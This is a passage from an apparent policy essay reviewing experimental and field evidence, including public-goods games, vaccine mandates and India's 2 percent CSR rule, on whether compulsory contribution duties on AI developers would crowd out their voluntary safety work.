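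Keser and colleagues split the subjects of each type into a more generous and a less generous half. Among the middle and richest types, the more generous half gave more under the progressive floor than under the equal one, so the progressive floor did more than take larger contributions from rich subjects who would otherwise have given little. Subjects of these types were also the most likely to give everything they had. Keser and colleagues conclude that the floors changed what subjects regarded as a fair share, which may be an argument for scaling a legal minimum to the size of the firm.

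The progressive floor's advantage took a few rounds to appear. In the first round, the three kinds of floor produced similar contributions, between 36.5 and 39 tokens per group, compared with 30.8 without a floor. Giving under the progressive floor then rose and stayed high until near the end. Subjects who had given a larger share than the rest of their group tended to reduce it in the next round, and those who had given a smaller share tended to raise it. Some of this movement is probably regression to the mean again, but conditional cooperators would also behave this way.

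### Groups that set their own floor

Generous people tend to want a floor. In Kocher and colleagues' second experiment, two thirds of subjects preferred the low floor to none, and seven eighths preferred the high one. Those who wanted the low floor gave an average of 7.8 tokens when there was no floor, compared with 4.2 among those who did not want it. Abraham and colleagues let half of their participants vote between floors of 100 and 300 crowns. Those who voted for 300 had given 500 crowns without a floor, more than twice as much as those who voted for 100. This is what one would expect from conditional cooperators who want assurance that others will give. It also suggests that developers who already contribute may support a duty that adds little to what they already do and mainly binds their rivals.

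Generous participants in Abraham and colleagues' study still cut back their contributions when the minimum was put to a vote. Whether people see a rule they voted for as more legitimate is a separate question.

Having each member propose a minimum contribution and making the lowest proposal binding on everyone has had better results. Proposing a high minimum is safe because a proposal only takes effect if it is the lowest, and then it binds everyone else too. A selfish player can therefore do no better than to propose the amount that would be best for the group if everyone gave it.

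Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, tested this rule with 116 groups of four, using existing data for many of the groups without a floor. The game had five phases of five periods. In 39 groups, members had no floor and could raise or lower their contributions freely. In the other 77, nobody could give less than in the previous period of the same phase, a restriction modelled on the Paris climate agreement. Of these 77, 37 had no floor, 22 had to start each phase by giving at least the lowest proposal, and 18 received the lowest proposal only as a suggestion.

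Alt and colleagues measured contributions on a scale from 0, the selfish level, to 100, the best level for the group. Among the restricted groups, those without a floor averaged about 25, those with a suggested floor about 34 and those with a binding floor about 49. The unrestricted groups averaged about 38. Even with a binding floor, contributions fell far short of the 100 implied by the theory, because the lowest proposal in each group was usually modest.

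Because the binding and suggested floors came from the same procedure, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of assurance. In the first phase, the two kinds of group agreed on similar floors and gave similar amounts above them. By the fifth phase, members of groups with a binding floor gave 12 points more than their floor, while members of groups with a suggested floor gave 9 points less than theirs.

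For each other group member who fell short of a suggested floor, a participant gave about 10 points less, relative to the floor, in the next phase. Almost all of this decline came from participants who had met the floor at the start, while those who had ignored it from the beginning did not change significantly. If some developers evade a statutory minimum, those that obey it could also start to give less, so weak enforcement may reduce total contributions by more than the amount the evaders withhold.

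The restriction on reducing contributions itself lowered giving. Among groups with no compulsory minimum, those under the restriction started each phase about 34 points lower than those free to give less later, and their average over the whole experiment was also lower. Participants held back because whatever they gave in one period became their minimum in the next. A law that based each developer's minimum on its past spending would create the same incentive, and developers that expected such a law might spend less before it passed.

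### From students to firms

Experiments of this kind can show cause and effect because they record what the same person gives with and without a compulsory minimum. They can also show that a minimum changes the behaviour of people it doesn't constrain, even when their payoffs stay the same.

It is harder to say whether companies would react the same way. In Kocher and colleagues' game, giving a token always lost the giver money, so anyone who gave more than the required minimum had some motive other than profit. The results could apply to a developer whose safety budget depends on the convictions of its founders or staff, or on its sense of what it owes compared with its peers. But a developer that funds shared research because doing so is profitable would respond to a levy as the models of profit-maximising firms describe.

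A company could also behave like a conditional cooperator for purely commercial reasons. Safety spending hurts a developer more if its rivals spend less on safety and use the savings to overtake it, and a compulsory minimum that binds those rivals reduces this disadvantage. The students in these experiments were not competing for customers, so the experiments did not test this kind of assurance, which could matter more to companies than fairness.

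One-shot experiments also have the weakness of recording only a first reaction. Alt and colleagues would have found little difference between binding and suggested floors if they had stopped after one phase. Abraham and colleagues note that only one of three laboratory studies comparing imposed floors with floors that subjects helped to choose found that choosing raised contributions substantially. That study, by Isaac and Norton, was also the only one that ran for several rounds. Repeated games are closer to the situation of developers, who deal with each other for years and can see at least some of what their rivals publish.

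The stakes were also small, and the experimenter gave participants the money. The students in Beijing took home about 44 yuan in the first experiment, enough for four canteen lunches. Keser and colleagues warn that people might respond differently if they had to earn what they gave, and they advise caution in applying their results to public policy. A company that plans its research budget over months may be less open to suggestion than a student with a few minutes to decide. But a legal minimum could easily become the figure its finance department plans around.

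For these reasons, the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to what developers would do. The difference between low and high floors deserves more weight because it appeared in both Beijing experiments and the Brno experiment. In all three, the low floor was 10 percent of what people had available to spend, less than a third of what they gave on average without a floor. The high floor was 30 or 35 percent, close to that average or above it. How a floor compares with what people already give seems to matter more than how demanding it looks.

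### When everyone must join

A participation duty can require a firm to join a scheme but let it contribute nothing. Game theorists have compared such arrangements with ones that let people stay out.

In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert give each player three options: join and pay one unit into a common pot, join without paying, or stay out for a small but certain income. The pot grows by a factor r, and everyone who joined shares it equally. If n players join, each player who pays gets back r/n units from their own payment. With r = 3, this is 0.6 units when five players join but 1.5 units when two join.

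The option to stay out can therefore restore cooperation. When free riders take over, there is almost nothing to share, and players do better by staying out. Groups shrink until contributing is worthwhile even for a selfish player. Contributors then do well, groups grow again, free riding becomes profitable and the cycle restarts. Szabó and Hauert cite earlier work by Hauert and co-authors (2002) showing that the option to stay out can sustain substantial cooperation among strangers without punishment, rewards or repeated meetings.

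In their own simulations, players on a grid interact with four neighbours and tend to copy whoever is doing better. When everyone had to join, contributors died out unless r was above about 4.5. When players could stay out, contributors survived at any r above 2. Above about 4.6, nobody stayed out, so the option made no difference. Compulsory participation was therefore harmful when the shared good was worth having but not valuable enough for contributors to survive without the option to stay out.

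Two features of the model limit how far it applies to AI. First, a player who stays out gets nothing from the pot, so the model fits an incident-sharing scheme that only members can read, but not published safety research, which outsiders can also use. Second, players in the compulsory version never have to contribute. The model therefore gives reason for caution about forcing firms to join a body where they can receive other members' reports without sharing their own, but it has no bearing on a duty to join and contribute.

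Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied the case in which outsiders also benefit. Their subjects could join an organisation that would penalise members who did not contribute in full. In theory, some players could gain by organising even if others stayed out and shared the benefits. In the experiment, groups mostly went ahead only when everyone had joined. Alt and colleagues describe a similar finding by Dannenberg and co-authors (2014), in which minimum contributions worked best when they applied to all participants instead of only those who had agreed to them.

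Willing contributors seem reluctant to commit themselves while others free-ride, even when committing would benefit them. This favours a duty on every developer over a voluntary scheme for goods that outsiders can use, such as open research or a published standard. If a scheme can reserve the good for its members, the threat of exclusion may already give firms enough reason to join.

Chessa and Loiseau (2024), in *Enhancing voluntary contributions in a public goods economy*, propose a middle ground between a compulsory minimum and complete freedom, in which contributors give either nothing or at least a set amount. For example, a developer might most like to give $3 million and lose satisfaction in proportion to the square of the distance from that amount. If the minimum is $4 million, it loses 1 unit of satisfaction by giving the minimum and 9 by giving nothing, so it gives the $4 million.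 It would give nothing only if the minimum were above $6 million. This example leaves out how contributors react to each other's larger gifts, but Chessa and Loiseau prove that a well-chosen minimum still raises total contributions without causing additional free riding.

Their result is theoretical, and it depends on setting the minimum well, which is difficult without knowing how much each firm is willing to give. Too high a minimum turns modest contributors into free riders, while too low a minimum might lead generous contributors to give less, as the low floors did in Beijing and Brno. Some charities already use the rule, and a research consortium could apply it to its membership fee without waiting for legislation. However, a developer that now gives nothing could continue to do so.

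## How being compelled affects motives

The effects discussed so far come from a duty changing contributors' budgets, their expectations of others or their idea of a fair share. Compulsion may also change why people contribute. Critics of mandates make three claims. People may take control as a sign of distrust and do less. A penalty may turn an obligation into something they can pay to escape. Anger at being compelled in one matter may lead them to refuse to contribute in another.

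### Control as a sign of distrust

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested whether people do less for someone who controls them. In their experiment, an "agent" had 120 points and could give any number of them to a "principal", who received two points for each point given. The principal could leave the agent free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. Each agent decided what to give for each case before learning the principal's choice.

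| Minimum | Average gift, agent free | Average gift, minimum imposed | Amount above the minimum, when imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 5.4 |

A minimum of 5 cut the average gift by half. Only the minimum of 20, which was higher than the average gift when there was no minimum, left the principal better off. If agents had cared only about money, any minimum would have helped the principal. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a signal of distrust.

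The effect was weaker in later tests. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with a total of 476 students. They again found that some agents gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The original result therefore seems to hold for some people, but it does not predict the average response well.

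The effect of a minimum also depends on who sets it and whom it binds. When Falk and Kosfeld's experimenters imposed a minimum of 10, agents gave more than when the principal chose the same minimum. In a related game where two people first make an informal agreement, a minimum makes people less willing to give if it binds only one of them, but not if it binds both. Both findings suggest that people resent being singled out more than they resent the minimum itself.

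A statute that applies to every frontier developer resembles a minimum set by the experimenter more than one set by the principal. It implies no judgment of any particular lab, and a lab that already contributes can assume that legislators were thinking of its rivals. A law drafted after one company's accident, with thresholds that only that company meets, would be easier to take personally, as would inspections in which officials treat a cooperative lab as a suspect.

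### Fines as prices

The best-known evidence that penalties can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Gneezy and Rustichini followed for 20 weeks in 1998 for *A Fine is a Price* (2000). The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of 10 minutes or more. The centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17.

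The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from Gneezy and Rustichini's published figures for each centre.

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The six centres averaged 6.5 late arrivals in the first week of the fine, slightly fewer than before, but 17.2 by the fourth week.

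One explanation is that the fine let parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting regard the extra time as a service they had bought. The service was cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. When the fine ended, parents could regard the same service as free.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess at the penalty for being late too often, which might have been the child's exclusion. When the centres introduced a small fine, parents could infer that nothing worse would happen. This fits the gradual rise in lateness, as parents tested over several weeks how much the centres would tolerate. It also explains why removing the fine did not reduce lateness, since parents had no reason to start fearing exclusion again.

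The study covered only ten centres in one city, and the effect may not be common. Online respondents who later imagined themselves as the parents said that a fine would make them more punctual, and they returned to their original answers once it was gone. People may misjudge how they would behave, but *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) examined actual behaviour and found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up.

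Drivers already knew that running a red light carried a penalty, so a higher fine could not reassure them as the first day-care fine may have reassured parents. The red-light fine was also 1,000 shekels when the day-care study took place, a hundred times what a late parent paid. Gneezy and Rustichini did not expect every fine to backfire, and thought it easy to imagine one so large that no parent would come late.

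The simplest danger for a contribution duty is a penalty that costs less than compliance. If a law requires a developer to pay $4 million into a research fund and the only consequence of not paying is a $1 million fine, the developer saves $3 million by breaking the law. A developer that used to contribute out of a sense of obligation might also decide that paying the fine satisfies that obligation. The legislature can avoid the first problem by making the developer pay the missing contribution as well as the fine. This would also make it harder to regard the fine as the price of an exemption.

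### Refusal in other matters

Almost any duty on AI developers would cover only some of the ways they can contribute to safety. A law might require them to report incidents, for example, but leave them free to decide whether to publish research or help write standards. If being required to report made developers less willing to do the other two, counting only incident reports would overstate the law's benefit.

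Researchers have studied this mostly with vaccines. In *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, Betsch and Böhm (2016) had 297 people play an online game about two successive vaccinations, with real money at stake. The first vaccination was compulsory for 144 people and voluntary for the other 153. The second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion made people with a rather negative attitude to vaccination angrier, and Betsch and Böhm report that uptake of the second vaccine fell by 39 percent as a result. Psychologists call this response reactance, an urge to restore a freedom that has been taken away.

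The effect occurred mainly among people who were already hesitant, so its total size depends on their number. If nine in ten developers support a duty and one resents it, even a large reaction by that one will do limited damage, unless it is the most important contributor.

In March 2020, Germany required measles vaccination for children in kindergarten and school but left other vaccinations voluntary, which made a natural test possible. Neufeind, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues surveyed 4,863 parents about six months later for *How a generally well-accepted measles vaccine mandate may lead to inequities* (2022). About 74 percent agreed with the requirement for children, and 14 percent said that it frustrated or annoyed them. The more the requirement annoyed parents, the less likely their children were to have other vaccinations and the less the parents intended to get them.

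That result fits reactance, but parents who distrust vaccines would probably both dislike the mandate and skip the other vaccinations, even if neither caused the other. Neufeind and colleagues included measures of confidence in vaccines and other attitudes in some of their analyses to reduce this problem. But they had only one survey, taken after the mandate began, so they could not observe whether the mandate had changed any parent's decisions.

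Experiments can handle this problem better, although many record only intentions. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) report surveys and two experiments with a total of 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. They concluded that anger about a COVID-19 vaccine mandate can make people less willing to have a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. But a partial mandate doesn't always lower overall willingness, and explaining how vaccination protects other people can prevent the anger.

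Evidence from actual vaccination rates is much less clear. At first, US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination appeared to have lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned mandates. Fitzgerald, in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, takeup*, reanalysed the data and found that this result depended on one control variable, the state's COVID-19 vaccination rate. Without that control, uptake of both vaccines was significantly higher in the mandate states.

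Controlling for the vaccination rate is a problem because a mandate may itself raise that rate. Suppose two states both have a 70 percent rate, but only one has a mandate. The state that needed a mandate to reach 70 percent probably has more hesitant residents, who are also less likely to get a flu vaccine. Comparing the two states would wrongly attribute the effect of that hesitancy to the mandate. Fitzgerald warns that the reversed result isn't causal either, since states with and without mandates differ in many other ways.

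Paid work is a closer comparison to an AI lab. Belot and Schröder (2016), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins and checked the accuracy of some of their work. Checking improved accuracy only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made workers less punctual whatever the penalty. It had no effect on theft, another way workers could have retaliated. If engineers respond in this way, a developer that checks its staff's compliance paperwork might lose some of the unpaid effort they put into shared tools, and no regulator would notice.

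### Rules that express a norm

A rule can also strengthen people's motives, because they learn from it what others regard as right. One sign of this is that the stated obligations slowed the decline in giving even with little enforcement. Rules may have more influence when the people bound by them chose them.

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions Are Non-deterrent*, had groups of three play a public goods game under a rule that penalised anyone who did not contribute fully. Under the mild version of the rule, the penalty was too small to make contributing profitable, so a selfish player would ignore it. The mild rule did little to raise contributions when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher when groups voted for it. Voting for the rule led people to expect others to cooperate, and those who expected this were more likely to cooperate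 themselves.

Groups that vote for a rule may cooperate more under it simply because they contain more cooperative people. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) separated this effect from the effect of voting itself. Subjects voted on whether to penalise players who exploited a cooperative partner. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes, and if it ignored them, it chose the rule at random. This made it possible to compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, but whose rule came from either the vote or the computer. The rule raised cooperation more when it came from the vote.

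Letting people choose does not always help. In Kocher and colleagues' experiments, low floors did no more to increase giving above the floor when a group member had chosen them than when the experimenters had imposed them. Having one randomly selected person decide may feel quite different from a majority vote.

Developers do not vote on statutes, but they can lobby for them, as Anthropic has with its draft federal bill. A company that asks for a reporting duty is unlikely to see it as an insult, but its competitors might, particularly if they think the company wrote the bill to suit itself. A standards body or research consortium could match the voting experiments more closely by letting members vote on the minimum contribution before it becomes binding.

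### When each effect dominates

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments on how incentives affect people's willingness to act for others. They found both crowding out and, less often, crowding in. They also identified four ways an incentive can change motives. It can reveal something about the person who imposed it, suggest what behaviour is appropriate, threaten a person's sense of autonomy, or influence the values people learn over time.

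The first two can strengthen or weaken motives. A required minimum may reveal that a principal distrusts the agent, or that a community takes a problem seriously. A fine may suggest that people may be late if they pay, or that lateness is wrong. This helps explain why similar rules produce opposite results, and why the stated purpose of a duty may matter as well as its amount.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also separate the effect of having an incentive at all from the effect of making it larger. Suppose a researcher volunteers 10 hours a month to maintain shared evaluation tools. Her employer introduces a penalty for doing too little, and the loss of goodwill reduces her work by 4 hours, however small the penalty is. If each $100 of penalty then adds an hour, a $200 penalty leaves her working 8 hours, less than before, and a $1,000 penalty raises her work to 16. If crowding out takes this form,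 small penalties are the most likely to backfire. The day-care fine and Falk and Kosfeld's minimum of 5 both fit this pattern. But a larger penalty may also cause more resentment, so increasing it is not always the solution.

Trust in whoever imposes the rule seems to matter too. In *Overcoming COVID-19 Vaccination Resistance*, Schmelz and Bowles (2021) used two surveys of the same Germans in 2020 and found that people were less willing to be vaccinated if the government made it compulsory. Opposition was stronger among those who had little trust in public institutions. In a 2022 follow-up, they found that opposition changed along with trust and beliefs about the vaccine. In more recent work on climate policy in Germany, they again found that many people who would willingly change their habits are less willing under enforcement. Neufeind and colleagues found that parents who trusted institutions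 more were less angry about the measles mandate.

This evidence all comes from what people told interviewers, but vaccination rates rose in France, Italy and Australia after those countries extended their mandates, according to studies that Neufeind and colleagues cite. People can resent a rule and still obey it. Enforcement can therefore make up for lost goodwill in the activity that a law covers, but not in voluntary work outside the law.

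Penalties also raise contributions on average when they come from other members of the group. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. In half the versions, players could pay to fine one another. In the first set of experiments, this raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but left players worse off on average because punishing was expensive. The effect on earnings ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain, and whether players could talk to each other predicted it better than any other feature of the game. Peer punishment differs from a law because no outside authority is involved, but the result counts against the idea that penalties usually destroy cooperation.

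### From people to companies

Few studies test whether compulsion changes motives in companies, and those that do mostly measure managers' behaviour. A company doesn't feel distrusted, and if its board contributes to shared safety research only to increase profit, a duty can change the costs and benefits of contributing but can't damage goodwill, because goodwill wasn't a motive.

Barkema (1995), in *Do Top Executives Work Harder When They Are Monitored?*, studied managers of Dutch firms. Managers who were supervised more closely worked shorter hours when the firm's chief executive supervised them personally, but longer hours when a parent company did. They may see supervision by a colleague as a judgement on them and supervision by a distant head office as routine. A general law is more like supervision by a head office, which again suggests that feeling distrusted would be a minor problem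 under such a law.

Contact with the people who enforce a duty could affect motives differently from the duty itself. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) followed Australian nursing homes between inspections and found that homes whose managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy tended to improve their compliance afterwards. This is weak evidence that trust caused the change, because inspectors may have been friendlier to managers who were already planning to improve. It is still some of the most relevant evidence available, because it concerns managers who answer for an organisation under a real law.

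At AI developers, motives probably matter most for three groups: founders with enough control to spend on safety out of conviction, researchers who choose projects and decide how much to share, and volunteers on standards committees. Founders are hard to predict because there are few of them and their reactions may depend on politics as much as on the duty. Researchers may not notice a levy, since their employer pays it, but they would notice a rule that made them log their hours or send each paper to a compliance team before publication.

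A duty to participate could affect existing committee volunteers most. Suppose ten people each volunteer 100 hours a year to work on a standard, and a law then makes companies send 20 more people for 40 hours each. If the original volunteers feel that their work has become a compliance exercise and cut their hours by 30 percent, the committee loses 300 hours and gains 800, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The standard may not improve, though, because the lost hours belong to the people who cared most about it, and the newcomers may have orders to protect their employers' interests.

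The day-care study can be explained by information instead of guilt, and that explanation applies to companies more easily than any of the other effects. Developers may do some voluntary safety work because they fear what a government would do if they neglected it. Until a law sets the penalty, they have to guess how severe that response would be. A statute with a small fixed penalty could reassure them, so even a company that feels no guilt might cut back on this work. A strict statute would have the opposite effect on developers that had expected a mild response. Legislators could keep some of the useful uncertainty by giving a regulator the power to raise the requirement if voluntary work declined.

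Companies can also lose a commercial reason to contribute if customers give them less credit for work the law requires. India's rule on spending 2 percent of profit on social projects helps test this possibility.

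## India's rule that firms spend 2% of profit on social projects

Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013 made India the first large economy to set a minimum for company spending on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning charitable, social and environmental work outside a company's ordinary business. Before the law, some of the firms it covers gave more than the minimum and many gave nothing. Their responses are evidence of how a spending floor affects real companies, which experiments with students can't provide.

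### What the rule requires

The rule took effect in April 2014 and covers any firm that passes at least one of three thresholds in a financial year: net worth of 5 billion rupees (about $77 million), sales of 10 billion rupees (about $154 million) or net profit of 50 million rupees (about $770,000). The firm must aim to spend at least 2 percent of its average pre-tax domestic profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). Its board must also set up a CSR committee and publish a CSR policy.

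Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, recount that the government first issued voluntary guidelines in 2009, which had little visible effect. News of a compulsory 2 percent requirement came out in August 2010, business groups objected, and the government settled on a "comply-or-explain" rule. The committee and the policy were compulsory, but a firm that spent less than 2 percent only had to give its reasons. Of 53 very large firms with usable data, about a third spent 2 percent or more in the first year, and nearly all the others explained why they hadn't. Many said the rule was new and they hadn't found enough worthy causes in time.

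A firm that neither spent nor explained faced a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 rupees for each further day, or about $5,800 for a full year. Each responsible officer faced the same fine.

The rule accepted spending on a broad range of causes, including education, health, poverty relief, the environment, the arts and some government programmes. It excluded spending in the normal course of business, spending that benefited employees or political parties, and spending outside India.

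*Choosing Beyond Compliance Over Dormancy* (Jain, Desai and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2019 amendment made the rule stricter by replacing comply-or-explain with fines of 50,000 to 2.5 million rupees and up to three years in prison. After strong opposition from business, the government did not enforce the prison clause. The amendment also made firms transfer unspent CSR money to government funds, such as the Prime Minister's Relief Fund, within six months of the end of the financial year. For a large firm, this transfer requirement matters more than the fine. Without it, a firm that owed 200 million rupees could have saved money by paying a 2.5 million rupee fine instead.

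Most research on Section 135 uses data from before these changes, so it shows what firms did under a weakly enforced floor.

### More firms gave, but the biggest givers cut back

Dharmapala and Khanna used company accounts from 2012 to 2015 to compare firms that passed the rule's thresholds with firms that did not. When the rule took effect, the probability that a covered firm reported any CSR spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the other firms. Average spending rose by about 6 million rupees, or 9 percent of what CSR-reporting firms spent in 2014. Among small firms, with profits under 100 million rupees, the probability of reporting any spending rose by only about 5 points, from a base of 8 percent.

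Some of this increase probably reflects better reporting. Before the rule, most firms did not have to disclose their CSR spending, and in 2014 only 893 of the 4,628 firms in the database gave a figure. Dharmapala and Khanna counted the rest as zero, so a firm that had funded a village school for years and first reported it in 2015 would look like a new donor. Jain and colleagues object that the Reliance and Tata groups described extensive CSR work in their annual reports without saying what it cost. But when Dharmapala and Khanna used only firms that gave figures, they still found an increase, of 9.7 million rupees.

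The profit threshold offers another test, because firms just above 50 million rupees in profit should be much like firms just below it. In 2015, those just above spent about 2.7 million rupees more. That difference is implausibly large, since 2 percent of 50 million is only 1 million. The estimate is also barely significant, and a few unusual firms may account for it. Dharmapala and Khanna advise treating it with considerable caution.

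The best evidence on firms that already gave a lot comes from the 100 largest companies, because the securities regulator made them disclose their CSR spending a year before the rule took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found 55 of these companies with spending figures for both years and no losses in either.

| Spending before the rule | Firms | 2013–14, billion rupees | 2014–15, billion rupees | Average share of profit |
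|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | 45 | 14.1 | 22.6 | 0.8 → 1.5 percent |
| 2 percent or more | 10 | 16.4 | 13.0 | 2.7 → 2.2 percent |
| All | 55 | 30.6 | 35.6 | – |

Ten firms had supplied more than half of the money. They cut their giving by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset 40 percent of the 8.5 billion that the other 45 firms added, and the total rose by about 17 percent. This resembles the earlier example in which firm A cuts its giving and firm B complies. On average, the ten firms had given 0.7 percentage points more than the required 2 percent of profit, and within a year that excess fell to 0.2 points.

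### High spenders inside and outside the rule

Ten firms are a small sample, and these ten were the top spenders in a single year. A firm that paid for a hospital in 2013–14 would have spent less the next year under any law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this regression to the mean by looking at firms that had spent between 1 and 2 percent of profit. The typical large firm spent about 1 percent, so if regression explained the whole pattern, these firms' spending should have fallen towards 1 percent, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points.

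That test is weaker than it looks because the law pushed these firms up towards 2 percent, which could have hidden a natural decline in their spending. Firms that already spent more had no such push. The large spike at exactly 2 percent in 2014–15 is more convincing, because firms moved there from both above and below, and regression to the mean would not make them cluster at the legal minimum.

Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, dealt with the problem by adding a comparison group of firms that had voluntarily spent more than 2 percent of profit but were too small for the rule to cover. Their later spending suggests what high spenders would have done without the rule. Tantri (2023), in *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, summarises the results, which cover about five years before and after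 the change.

Among high spenders covered by the rule, CSR spending fell from 10.8 percent of profit to about 3.6 percent, a drop of 67 percent. But high spenders outside the rule also cut back sharply. Relative to them, the covered firms reduced their CSR spending by 7.87 million rupees, or about 30 percent of their earlier average. The gap between 67 and 30 percent suggests that much of the raw decline was regression to the mean. Measuring CSR as a share of profit adds to this effect, because a firm that usually gives 1 million rupees out of a profit of 50 million looks like a high spender, at 10 percent, in a year when its profit drops to 10 million.

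The firms outside the rule are smaller, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a covered firm spends 30 million rupees, an exempt one spends 1 million, and both halve their spending for reasons unrelated to the law. The gap between them shrinks by 14.5 million, which looks like an effect of the law. Rajgopal and Tantri's second measure, CSR as a share of a firm's assets, largely avoids this problem. It also fell by about a third relative to firms outside the rule, so size probably doesn't explain the result.

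Using a comparison group doesn't correct for the law's change in what counts as social spending. Suppose a firm gave 3 percent of its profit before the law, including 1 percent for a school for employees' children. Section 135 doesn't count the school, so the firm might report 2 percent afterwards while paying for the same things. A firm outside the rule had no reason to change its accounts. Jain and colleagues rule out any direct comparison of spending before and after the law because the definition changed. That is too strict for large differences, but some of the measured 30 percent could be relabelling.

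The true figure could also be higher. If the law changed what customers and managers everywhere saw as a normal level of giving, high-spending firms that the rule didn't cover may have cut back too, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

### When giving no longer sets a firm apart

Companies often give to look good, which works partly because other firms don't give. Economists call this signalling, which means taking a costly action to show a quality that outsiders can't observe directly. Customers, for example, may take voluntary giving as a sign that a firm treats people decently and makes reliable products. Once every firm must give, customers can infer less about a firm from its giving.

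Dharmapala and Khanna give the example of responsible firms that spend 4 percent of profit on CSR while the others spend nothing. If the law makes the others spend 2 percent, the responsible firms might need to spend 8 percent to remain distinguishable. They may decide this costs too much and spend 2 percent like everyone else.

A legal minimum doesn't have to make firms that spend more cut back to it. Suppose a reputation for responsibility is worth 10 million rupees a year to a firm, which earns it by outspending its rivals on CSR by 6 million. Before the law, the rivals spend nothing, so the firm spends 6 million and gains 4 million. If a law makes everyone spend 3 million, the firm needs to spend 9 million to keep its lead. The 6 million above the minimum is still less than the reputation is worth, so the firm should raise its spending. It would drop to the minimum only if the reputation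 became worth less than 6 million, perhaps because customers began to assume that all CSR was compulsory, or if the extra projects became more expensive.

In India, firms that had been spending heavily on social projects cut back. Tantri suggests that they may have run out of worthwhile projects, and that the law made every project more expensive to approve and document. Executives also noticed that others saw their giving differently. In Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), one says that charitable giving used to build reputation but had become a matter of legal compliance.

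Advertising provides some evidence for the signalling explanation. High spenders under the rule increased their advertising by about 25 percent, an increase about as large as their cut in CSR. They also published less about their CSR and used fewer words that conveyed virtue or product quality. Managers would have had no reason to advertise more if they had cut CSR only because they had come to regard 2 percent as the right amount to give, or because they had lost their enthusiasm for giving once the law required it. Still, some of the rise in advertising may be ordinary growth.

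Dharmapala and Khanna found that the share of covered firms that advertised at all fell by about 2 percentage points. This is probably compatible with the rise in advertising, because most covered firms had given little before. New donors may have used their compulsory CSR in place of some advertising, while former high spenders replaced CSR with advertising. Both responses fit the idea that firms treat CSR and advertising as alternative ways of buying goodwill.

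The high spenders' return on assets also fell, by about 8 percent of its earlier level. The law did not require them to give more than they already gave, so the decline suggests that voluntary giving had benefited them financially, although the paperwork may have contributed to the decline. Share prices are less informative. When the finance minister announced in July 2019 that breaking the rule would become a crime, high spenders' shares fell by 0.8 percent, but covered firms in general fell by 1.2 percent, so investors may simply have disliked stricter regulation. The minister withdrew the plan five weeks later, and the high spenders' shares appeared to recover.

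Giving may never have been worth much to most firms. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) estimated that news of the 2 percent requirement reduced the value of firms just above the profit threshold by about 3 percent, which is more than the cost of the giving. That estimate is only marginally significant, and the abstract of the journal version (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) omits it. If it is roughly right, the firms that the law forced to start giving had good commercial reasons not to give before.

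### Whether total spending rose

Accounts of Rajgopal and Tantri's research disagree on whether Section 135 increased overall CSR spending. Columbia Business School's 2022 summary states that the law reduced it, citing a 33 percent decline, but that figure applies only to firms that previously spent heavily. The published paper's abstract claims only that those firms cut back. Tantri reports that overall spending rose by 82 percent.

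An earlier Columbia Business School article puts the cut among high spenders at 67 percent. This matches the raw fall from 10.8 to 3.6 percent of profit, before any comparison with firms outside the rule. The article also cites data from the auditor KPMG in which overall CSR spending grew by about 20 percent.

| Source | Firms | Comparison | Change in CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dharmapala and Khanna | 55 of the 100 largest | Year before the rule and first year under it | +17 percent |
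| Dharmapala and Khanna | The 10 of these at 2 percent or more | Same | −21 percent |
| Tantri | All firms studied | About five years before and after | +82 percent |
| Tantri | Earlier high spenders | Before and after, relative to those outside the rule | −30 percent |
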